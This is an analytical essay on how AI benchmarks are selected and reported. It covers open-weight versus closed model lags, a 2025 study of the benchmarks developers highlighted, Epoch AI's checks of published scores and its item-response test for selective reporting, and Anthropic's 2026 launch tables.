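Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed models on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low for the same reason, and suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

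That is a plausible explanation, but 17 benchmarks can't establish it. Private tests may also be newer or harder, or cover different skills. The gap isn't always wider on private tests, either. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, it was wider on the public science test than on the private physics test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses held-out tests. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, using benchmarks in five domains. DeepSeek's own results give a very different impression. On the fifteen tests with full results in its table, V4 Pro averaged 2.4 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. On a set of 285 hacking challenges that CAISI used, by contrast, V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, according to Doolpa's *NIST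 CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the challenges.)

According to Doolpa, critics on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a hit piece and objected that held-out tests such as PortBench are biased against open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare them for those tests. Doolpa also reports CAISI's reply that it had committed to the list of tests before seeing V4 Pro's results.

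The critics' argument is weak. Developers of closed models can't prepare for a private test either, and if a model needs preparation to do well, its public scores overstate what it can do on unfamiliar work. A better objection is that a tester can run an open-weight model on its own computers but has to send its questions to a closed model's developer, so a private test may gradually become less private for developers of closed models. CAISI's reply rules out choosing tests to fit the results, but it doesn't show that the list was balanced to begin with, and an American agency comparing American and Chinese models has an obvious stake in the outcome.

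CAISI's second estimate was similar, though. In July 2026 it found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

In cybersecurity, the lag is also somewhat longer than Epoch AI's general average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* among Epoch AI's new work in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and placed it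 significantly below the newest closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), although it was three points from the top of the general index that same month.

### A forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

Comparing models on a composite rather than on its parts can change the result even when every score comes from the same tester. On 22 June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and drew a trend line through its past values. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

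Dborin then repeated the measurement on 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis and averaged the lags. This time the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

The two results are compatible, because the lag on a composite isn't the average of the lags on its tests. Suppose the best closed score on test i rises by rᵢ points a month and open-weight models are Lᵢ months behind. The gap on that test is rᵢLᵢ points. If the test has weight wᵢ, the composite's lag is the total gap divided by the composite's monthly rise:

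composite lag = (w₁r₁L₁ + … + wₙrₙLₙ) / (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)

The composite therefore gives extra weight to the tests where scores are rising fastest. In an invented example with two equally weighted tests, closed models gain 4 points a month in coding and 1 point a month in knowledge.

| | Coding lag | Knowledge lag | Average of the two lags | Lag on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 months | 1 month | 5 months | 7.4 months |
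| A year later | 1 month | 9 months | 5 months | 2.6 months |

A straight line through the composite's two lags would reach zero six and a half months later. Meanwhile, open-weight models would be nine months behind in knowledge, and the gap would be growing. Something like this probably happened in Dborin's data, since he attributes much of the models' total improvement to coding.

The 18 measures behind the flat line also have problems. Four are themselves composites, including the Intelligence Index, so some tests count more than once. Others are saturated tests such as MATH-500. On these, an open-weight model can be a fraction of a point below a score that closed models reached long ago, and its lag then grows every day even though the difference in scores is meaningless.

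Open-weight models had not caught up with closed models by the forecast date. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index, and a day later EconoTimes reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Dborin fitted the forecast line to an older version with different tests, so this is an imperfect check. But even on version 4.3.2, which suited Kimi far better, it was 3 points behind in October. Raschka's figure of three months is closer to the flat line's five months than to the forecast's zero, although the Progress Index and Dborin's 18 measures aren't directly comparable.

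Dborin is the founder of Doubleword, a company that runs AI models, and would probably benefit if people believed that free models were about to equal expensive ones. The article's title supports that belief, but in the text Dborin treats the forecast half as a joke and uses the flat line to undermine it.

### Which differences come from the tests

The estimates disagree less than their numbers suggest, because many of them answer different questions.

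| Source | Period | Models and tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Daily average, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Mozilla | 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 5 points |
| Dborin | To June 2026 | Average over 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
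| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The change from 3 points to 12 shows the effect of benchmark selection most clearly, because the tester and the models stayed the same and only a few days passed. Whatever causes the difference between public and private tests, a compiler can shorten or lengthen the measured lag by several months by choosing how much of each to include. Selection also accounts for much of the difference between DeepSeek's table and CAISI's verdict, although the two also had different testers.

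Epoch AI's figures of four and six months, however, come from identical scores, as do Raschka's 64 and 93 days. Changing the benchmarks would not reconcile the figures in either pair, so readers have to decide which definition of the gap is relevant. Someone planning for the spread of a dangerous capability would want to know when people could download the model, which makes the 26-point gap of late October as relevant as the 12-point one.

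The cybersecurity estimates cover only one field, so a longer lag there is consistent with a shorter one overall. The gap between countries is also different from the open-weight lag, but people easily confuse them because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and on 3 December it was 177 days behind, almost three months further back than Kimi.

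## Which benchmarks eleven AI developers chose to publish in 2025

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model in its index, but a developer can choose different benchmarks each time it announces a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the 2025 announcements of eleven developers, and 63.2% of those benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements.

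### How the researchers collected the lists

The researchers chose developers whose models did well in Chatbot Arena and were listed as notable in Stanford's annual AI Index report. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Together they released 139 models in 2025, of which 35 were closed, 94 open-weight and 10 fully open-source.

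For each release, the researchers read the main announcement, usually a press release or company blog post, and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. These are the highlighted benchmarks. Of the 139 releases, 112 had at least one. The researchers merged variants of the same test unless a variant worked in a fundamentally different way. In the analysis, they treated different sizes of one model as a single release, because some developers publish many more sizes than others.

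The dataset leaves out model cards, the technical documents (also called system cards) in which developers describe a model's tests, limits and safety. It was built to study how developers advertise a model's abilities to the general public, few of whom read model cards. The dataset therefore can't show that a developer kept a result secret, because a test missing from an announcement may be in the model card published the same day.

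To rank the tests by popularity, Baack and colleagues used the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

Under this rule, a test that one developer highlights in sixteen releases scores 4, the same as a test that four developers highlight once each. A plain count of releases would have favoured the benchmarks highlighted by whichever company released the most models.

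### A long list with a small common core

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 were each used by only one developer. Of these, 89 (38.5% of the total) appeared in a single release, and the other 57 appeared in more than one release from the same developer. Seventeen benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more of the eleven developers.

The most widely used test, AIME 2025, consists of that year's questions from an American school mathematics competition and appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most frequent test appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. All three percentages fit a total of 94 releases, which is probably what remains of the 139 after merging different sizes of the same model and excluding announcements without benchmarks. If 44 of 94 announcements include AIME 2025, two announcements picked at random will both include it only about 22% of the time. For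 the fifteenth test, the chance is about 2%. Announcements alone therefore provide few shared tests for averaging several models' scores.

The figure of 63.2% makes the lists look more scattered than they are, though, because a test that appeared once counts the same as one that appeared forty times. Baack and colleagues' published distribution implies at least 680 benchmark mentions, so the 89 tests that appeared only once make up 38.5% of the list but at most 13% of the mentions. A typical announcement combines a few familiar tests with some that rarely appear in other announcements.

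Some of the variety also comes from counting successive editions separately. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, both among the five most popular tests, are two benchmarks in the dataset, although a developer that switched from one to the other was only using the newer edition of the same test.

### Different favourites in China and the West

The popularity ranks differ a good deal between groups of developers:

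| Benchmark | What it tests | Overall | Western | Chinese | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | Academic questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
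| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in 14 languages | 11 | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |

AIME 2025 ranks first overall, although it ranks only third in each of the four groups. Western developers preferred GPQA Diamond and MMMU, Chinese developers preferred LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, and each of these four tests was less popular with the other developers. Like AIME 2025, BigBird came first overall without leading in any one category, since it had the best average on Long Range Arena but didn't win any of its tasks.

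MMMLU has the widest gap in the table, ranking 8th in the West and 45th in China. OpenAI commissioned this translation of MMLU, and most of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions concern the West, which may be why Chinese developers seldom advertise it. MMMU ranks 2nd in the West and 30th in China, but only models that can read images can take that test.

The columns for closed and Western releases look alike, as do those for open-weight and Chinese releases. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and because the two divisions overlap so heavily, the published ranks don't establish that making a model downloadable leads its developer to prefer LiveCodeBench.

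Western and Chinese developers agree more on the top benchmarks than their first choices suggest. AIME 2025, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench Verified rank third, fourth and fifth in both groups. Further down the rankings, they agree much less. The paper's percentages imply that Western developers highlighted 128 benchmarks and Chinese developers 167, with only 64 in common.

The popular tests also overlap in content. Baack and colleagues class ten of the top fifteen as mathematics tests, although one of the ten, GPQA Diamond, contains only chemistry, physics and biology by their own breakdown. An average of the most popular benchmarks would therefore give mathematics a large hidden weight, even if its compiler did not intend it.

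### Developers' own tests and changing labels

Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they reported their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Creating a benchmark gives a developer an advantage even if it grades its model honestly, because it decides which skills count and can build the test around work its model is good at. Most of that advantage disappears once rivals publish their own scores on the test, as Google, Anthropic or Meta can do with OpenAI's MMMLU, so a benchmark used only by its creator is more suspicious.

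Baack and colleagues believe that developers are creating more of the benchmarks they highlight. They point out that 52.8% of the 36 developer-made benchmarks date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset. Developers' own tests therefore tend to be newer, but the dataset covers announcements from only one year, so we can't tell from it whether developers relied on their own tests less in 2023 or 2024.

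A similar caution applies to the finding that industry has overtaken universities as a source of benchmarks. Companies employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0%. For tests released in 2025 that Western developers highlighted, companies' share was 64.5%. These are percentages of people, so a test with a hundred authors counts a hundred times as much as a test with one. "Industry" also includes companies with no model in the comparison.

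Developers also disagree about what a given test measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have also listed it under agents. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba has listed it under headings including "post-training" and "text".

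How a benchmark is categorized can change an average that gives each category equal weight, though it doesn't affect a plain mean of all the tests. Suppose such an average has two categories, coding with five tests and reasoning with one, and LiveCodeBench is one of the coding tests. Its weight is a fifth of coding's half, or 10%. Moving it to reasoning, where there would be only two tests, raises its weight to 25%. A developer strong on LiveCodeBench would gain from the move, even though no tests were added or removed.

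### Good reasons to change the list

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". They have strong evidence that the benchmarks don't work as standard measurements, because announcements are hard to compare with one another. But calling them narrative devices is a claim about why developers choose certain tests, and counting the tests can't establish their reasons.

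Fragmentation and cherry-picking can each occur without the other. Suppose eleven developers all run the same ten tests and each publishes its best four, which are a matter of luck. Every announcement would be cherry-picked, yet on average fewer than 3% of the tests would appear in only one developer's list, so the field would look united. If instead each developer published every result it had, but one sold to programmers, another to hospitals and a third to Chinese schools, their lists might have nothing in common.

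Saturation is one legitimate reason to replace old benchmarks with new ones. Almost 72% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 had come out within the previous three years.

Measuring new abilities also requires new tests. The dataset's twelve benchmarks of what Baack and colleagues call strategic planning (working out and carrying out the steps towards a goal) all date from 2025. Over the year, mathematics, coding and general knowledge tests became less common in announcements, while agentic tests became steadily more common. Developers were selling agents by then, and a school mathematics exam measures little of what an agent does.

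Developers also have different customers. A developer with many Chinese users has good reason to report Chinese-language tests, however those tests affect an average, and a company that sells a small, cheap model may care more about speed and cost than about graduate-level physics.

Evidence of errors is a good reason to drop a test, but it seems to have had little influence on developers' choices. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that report. The exam was new that year and developers were still adopting it, so the criticism may have slowed its spread somewhat, but didn't stop it.

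The dataset can't show whether a developer chose tests for their flattering results, because that would require its scores on the tests it left out and, ideally, the date it settled the list. Epoch AI has since tested for flattering selection using its own scores. The dataset also has no safety tests, because no announcement highlighted one. Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put those results in model cards.

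### Accurate scores on chosen tests

Epoch AI checked whether developers had announced accurate scores for GPQA Diamond, the most popular test among Western developers. For each of eight developers, it took the strongest model that it had also tested itself and compared the developer's score with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
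| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score to test whether the difference was too large to be chance. The largest differences, for Llama and Mistral, were exactly one standard error, well short of the almost two needed for significance. Epoch AI also found no signs that developers had let a model answer each question many times and kept the most common answer, which can raise a score.

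This is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but the test could easily miss a small exaggeration. Because the standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, a developer could overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points without a statistically significant difference. Epoch AI's standard errors also seem to include variation from the choice of test questions. Everyone uses the same 198 questions, so this variation affects both scores equally, and a stricter check could have excluded it. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That may be due to chance or slightly better prompts. A difference of that size matters little among these eight models, whose scores span more than 35 points, but one point now moves a model several places at the top of a GPQA Diamond leaderboard.

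For the eighth published score, Epoch AI used a GPQA result for Mistral Large from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral had reported none itself. The model scored far below the other seven, but it was also the oldest, which may fully explain why Mistral reported no score. Whatever the reason, rerunning tests to catch false scores would not detect an omission like this one.

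Epoch AI's result may not apply to less popular tests. A developer that inflated its GPQA score would risk being caught, because several outside organisations run that test on every major model, but few outsiders have reason to rerun a benchmark that only one company uses.

### What developers disclose

Developers have no common standard for which tests to announce, but some good habits have developed. The most useful is publishing a fuller set of results in a system card. R&D World (2026) compiled results from the card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. (The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations.) The card included two tests on which the older Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, Humanity's Last Exam with tools (64.7% to 64.5%) and the computer-use test OSWorld-Verified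 (85.4% to 85.0%). A company that published only flattering results would have left those out. But the developer also decides what goes into the card, and Baack and colleagues doubt that published benchmarks reflect everything a company runs internally.

Developers are also expected to state the settings of each test. For models with strict safeguards, these now include what happens when the model refuses a question. Anthropic, for example, offers a fallback in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions that Claude Fable 5 refuses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond depending on how the tester counted refusals, so readers can't interpret that score without knowing which rule applied. The choice changed the model's score on the overall Vals AI index by only about a point.

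The scores reported for rival models need the same care. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that whoever presents a new model usually chooses both the benchmarks and the competitors, and often reruns the competitors. They cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than ordinary numerical methods. In 60 of those papers, the researchers understated how well the older methods performed.

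A rival's score can also be out of date. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. Chan compared Opus with the newer GPT-4 Turbo and found that Turbo did better on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Anthropic's report mentioned the higher results in a footnote. Chan still thought Opus slightly the better model, but the older scores had made its lead look larger than it was.

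The last of these habits is to include tests that a rival wins. Publishing a loss makes a developer's model look worse, so it is better evidence of good faith than a long list of wins. It doesn't prove that the list is balanced, since one narrow loss among a dozen wins does the developer little harm.

### Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026

The lists of benchmarks that developers publish change quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, its flagship autumn release, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) counted fourteen benchmarks in the launch table. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also lists fourteen, with scores for two earlier Claude models and two rivals. Only one of the benchmarks on that page, Humanity's Last Exam, was among the fifteen most popular of 2025.

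The table below compares those fourteen with tests from the Fable 5 release in June. Most of the June entries come from R&D World and a forum thread titled *System Card*, which both drew on Anthropic's technical document. The FrontierCode entry comes from The Decoder's news report on the launch, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A dash means these sources list no test of that kind.

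| Area | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.2 launch table, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond, CritPt | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, protein binder design |
| Mathematics | RiemannBench, ArXivMath | – |
| Academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam |
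| Web search | BrowseComp | WANDR |
| Computer use | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.1 |
| Office and freelance work | GDP.pdf | AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase, Remote Labor Index |
| Cybersecurity | – | CyScenarioBench, CVE Rediscovery |
| Long documents | GraphWalks | – |
| Robotics | – | RoboDojo Sim |
| Reading charts | – | Chartography |

Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in both columns under the same name, though the November table has only the version with tools. FrontierCode and OSWorld appear there in new editions. The comparison overstates how many tests Anthropic dropped, because a system card is always longer than a launch table, and some of the June tests may well be in the November card.

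The release in between, Fable 5.1 in September, had more in common with the November release. Digital Pakistan reported its scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it reached 52.6%, and on CursorBench, a coding test from the company Cursor. The November table includes the same Terminal-Bench-Science score for Fable 5.1 but not CursorBench. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic named four cybersecurity tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. The November launch table has two different ones.

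Saturation explains why several of the benchmarks were dropped. Mythos 5 had already scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in June. Saturation doesn't explain why CritPt and RiemannBench were dropped, since Mythos 5 scored only 28.6% and 55.0% on them. On the hard subset of CritPt's second version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 11 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Anthropic may have left CritPt out of the launch table because Fable 5.2 did poorly on it, or because physics problems mattered less to the customers it had in mind, and the table doesn't show which.

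The added benchmarks are just as hard to interpret. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. Robot control is a new ability for Claude models, so Anthropic had good reason to report it. But a model is also likely to have its largest lead in a new ability, because rivals may not have worked on it yet. A developer that only means to report what is new will therefore still tend to add tests that favor its model.

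Anthropic followed most of the good habits. It included AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon won by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 had led that test in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so Anthropic didn't drop the test when it lost the lead. It reported two measures for AA-Briefcase, including an Elo rating on which the cheaper Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.2 by 1800 to 1785. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the charts from the announcement and the system card and found that Opus 5.5 also kept an edge on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that isn't among the fourteen.

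The system card also covers much that the launch table leaves out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its contents biological threats, influence campaigns, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and a report on capabilities by the outside evaluator METR. Baack and colleagues saw the same division in 2025, with abilities in the announcement and safety in the card.

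Anthropic's notes to the table disclose details that an average of the scores would hide. In three of the fourteen rows, the score in the Fable column belongs to Mythos 5.2, which most customers can't use. On CyScenarioBench, each company's score comes from different tasks, so Mythos's 76.3% isn't really a lead over the 61% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Gemini at medium.

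Gemini has no score on seven of the fourteen tests, and three tests have no score from any of Fable's rivals. Fable's three largest leads over Astra are on RoboDojo, the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam, none of which has a Gemini score. Fable's comparisons with Astra and Gemini therefore rest on different tests, so the size of its lead over one can't be compared with its lead over the other.

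The choice of rivals also limits what the table can show. It includes no open-weight models, although Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days earlier, and it omits Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi led in October.

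## Epoch AI's test of whether developers report the benchmarks that flatter them

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) checked whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they don't, using results that Epoch AI had produced itself or collected from others. Models looked slightly more capable on the advertised benchmarks, but chance could easily explain the difference.

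Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the work and is one of the eight developers it covers.

### One scale for models and tests

A plain mean is only fair if every model has taken the same tests. Epoch AI's data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed that each score depends on three hidden numbers, and estimated those numbers from the scores:

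score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, a single number that stays the same on every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much stronger model scores close to 100%, and a much weaker one scores close to 0%.

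The last number, α, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates it with two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite that uses the same formula. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A small difference in capability near the benchmarks' shared difficulty therefore changes ARC-AGI scores more, but WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

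The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The theory uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because question-level results are often unavailable. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

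The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

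### Two models with one test in common

Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a middling one, and model B has taken the middling one and a hard one. All three tests have a slope of 1. The scores are invented:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | – |
| Middling | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | – | 27% |
| Mean of the available scores | 69% | 50% |

A's mean is 19 points higher because its developer published scores on an easier pair of tests. B did much better on the only test that both took.

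Rearranging the formula as C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α lets us place the models on one scale. A score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the test, 73% puts it 1 unit above, 50% puts it level and 27% puts it 1 unit below. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, A's capability is 2, because A scored 88% on it. A scored 50% on the middling test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. B scored 73% on the middling test, so its capability is 3, and it scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4.

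The formula also predicts the missing scores. A would get about 12% on the hard test and B about 95% on the easy one. Over all three tests, A would average 50% and B 65%. If B had not taken the middling test, a third model that had taken both the easy and hard tests could still have linked the two lists. Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so the method needs many such links.

This removes the advantage of publishing easy tests, but not the advantage of publishing tests that suit a particular model, because the formula adjusts only for how hard a test is for models in general. If B scored 50% on another test with a difficulty of 4, that result alone would suggest a capability of 4 instead of 3, whether B got lucky, had special training or was unusually good at the subject.

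### Scores near the ceiling

The curve flattens near 100%. With a slope of 1, an extra 0.1 units of capability adds about 2.5 points to a score of 50% but only about half a point to a score of 95%, so a score of 95% fits a wide range of capabilities and has little influence on the estimate. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are held fixed, a test on which a model scores 50% has about 28 times the weight of a test with the same slope on which it scores 95%.

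Adding six saturated tests to a plain mean shrinks the leader's advantage, but here it would hardly change either model's estimated capability. The curve causes a different problem when a benchmark's answer key contains errors. If 5% of the key is wrong, even a perfect model may score only 95%, and the formula will count the missing points as a lack of capability.

Scores near zero are equally uninformative. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

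### Dropping benchmarks and changing the anchor

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on which benchmarks they include. To see how much, they refitted the formula 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

That is good evidence that the measured pace doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about rankings, because two leading models can swap ranks without affecting the long-run trend. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of deliberately selecting benchmarks, because it removed them at random.

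Changing the anchor benchmark made very little difference to the estimates. This is unsurprising, because the anchor mainly sets the zero and the unit of the scale.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. They searched the developers' blog posts, papers and videos, and found reported scores for 26 benchmarks but not for the other 15. If developers were training for the tests they report, or reporting only the tests that suit their models, models should look more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks than on the others.

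The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models.

They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. The two estimates need a common scale, so one benchmark had to serve as the anchor in both groups. The researchers took the average difference between the models' two capabilities, then repeated the whole procedure with other anchors. (They report 20 anchors, although nine and ten benchmarks make 19.)

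On average, capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with two months of progress, which fits the faster pace they found after the spring of 2024. At their overall pace of 0.55 units a year, the same difference is about 2.6 months of progress.

To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, Ho and colleagues ignored the labels and randomly split the remaining benchmarks into two equal groups, 100 times for each anchor. The p-value is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers "optimizing for or strategically reporting benchmark scores".

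### What the test could have missed

The p-values allow a rough estimate of how large a gap the test could detect. If the differences from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant. The lower figure applies if the test counted differences in either direction, the higher one if it counted only one direction. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The test could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the whole spread of the ten best models.

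Nineteen benchmarks is a small sample, and it leaves out the tests developers advertise most. The age limit excluded GPQA Diamond, which dates from 2023, along with MMLU and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. None of the four most popular benchmarks in the 2025 announcements is among the nine.

The definition of a reported benchmark is also very broad. If one developer mentions a test even once, the test goes in the "optimized-for" group for every company's models. Suppose Anthropic reports a coding test because Claude is good at it, and Google reports an image test because Gemini is good at that. Both tests count as reported, so Claude's weakness on the image test offsets its strength on the coding test, and the reverse happens for Gemini. The average then doesn't reveal that both companies chose flattering tests.

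With enough developers, there might be no unreported tests left to serve as a comparison group. If eight developers each published their four luckiest results from the same ten tests, the chance that none of them published a given test's result would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, so usually every test would count as reported.

The formula also largely hides gains that all models share equally. If training for the reported tests raised every model's capability on them by 1 unit, the scores would be the same as if those tests were 1 unit easier, because (C + 1) − D equals C − (D − 1). The fit would lower the tests' estimated difficulty and leave the difference between the two groups at zero, apart from a small effect of the penalty on extreme values. A uniform gain would not change a ranking, so it matters less for comparing models than for judging how good they are. But the method would also understate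 uneven gains, because the anchor's scores appear in both estimates and tend to keep the two averages close.

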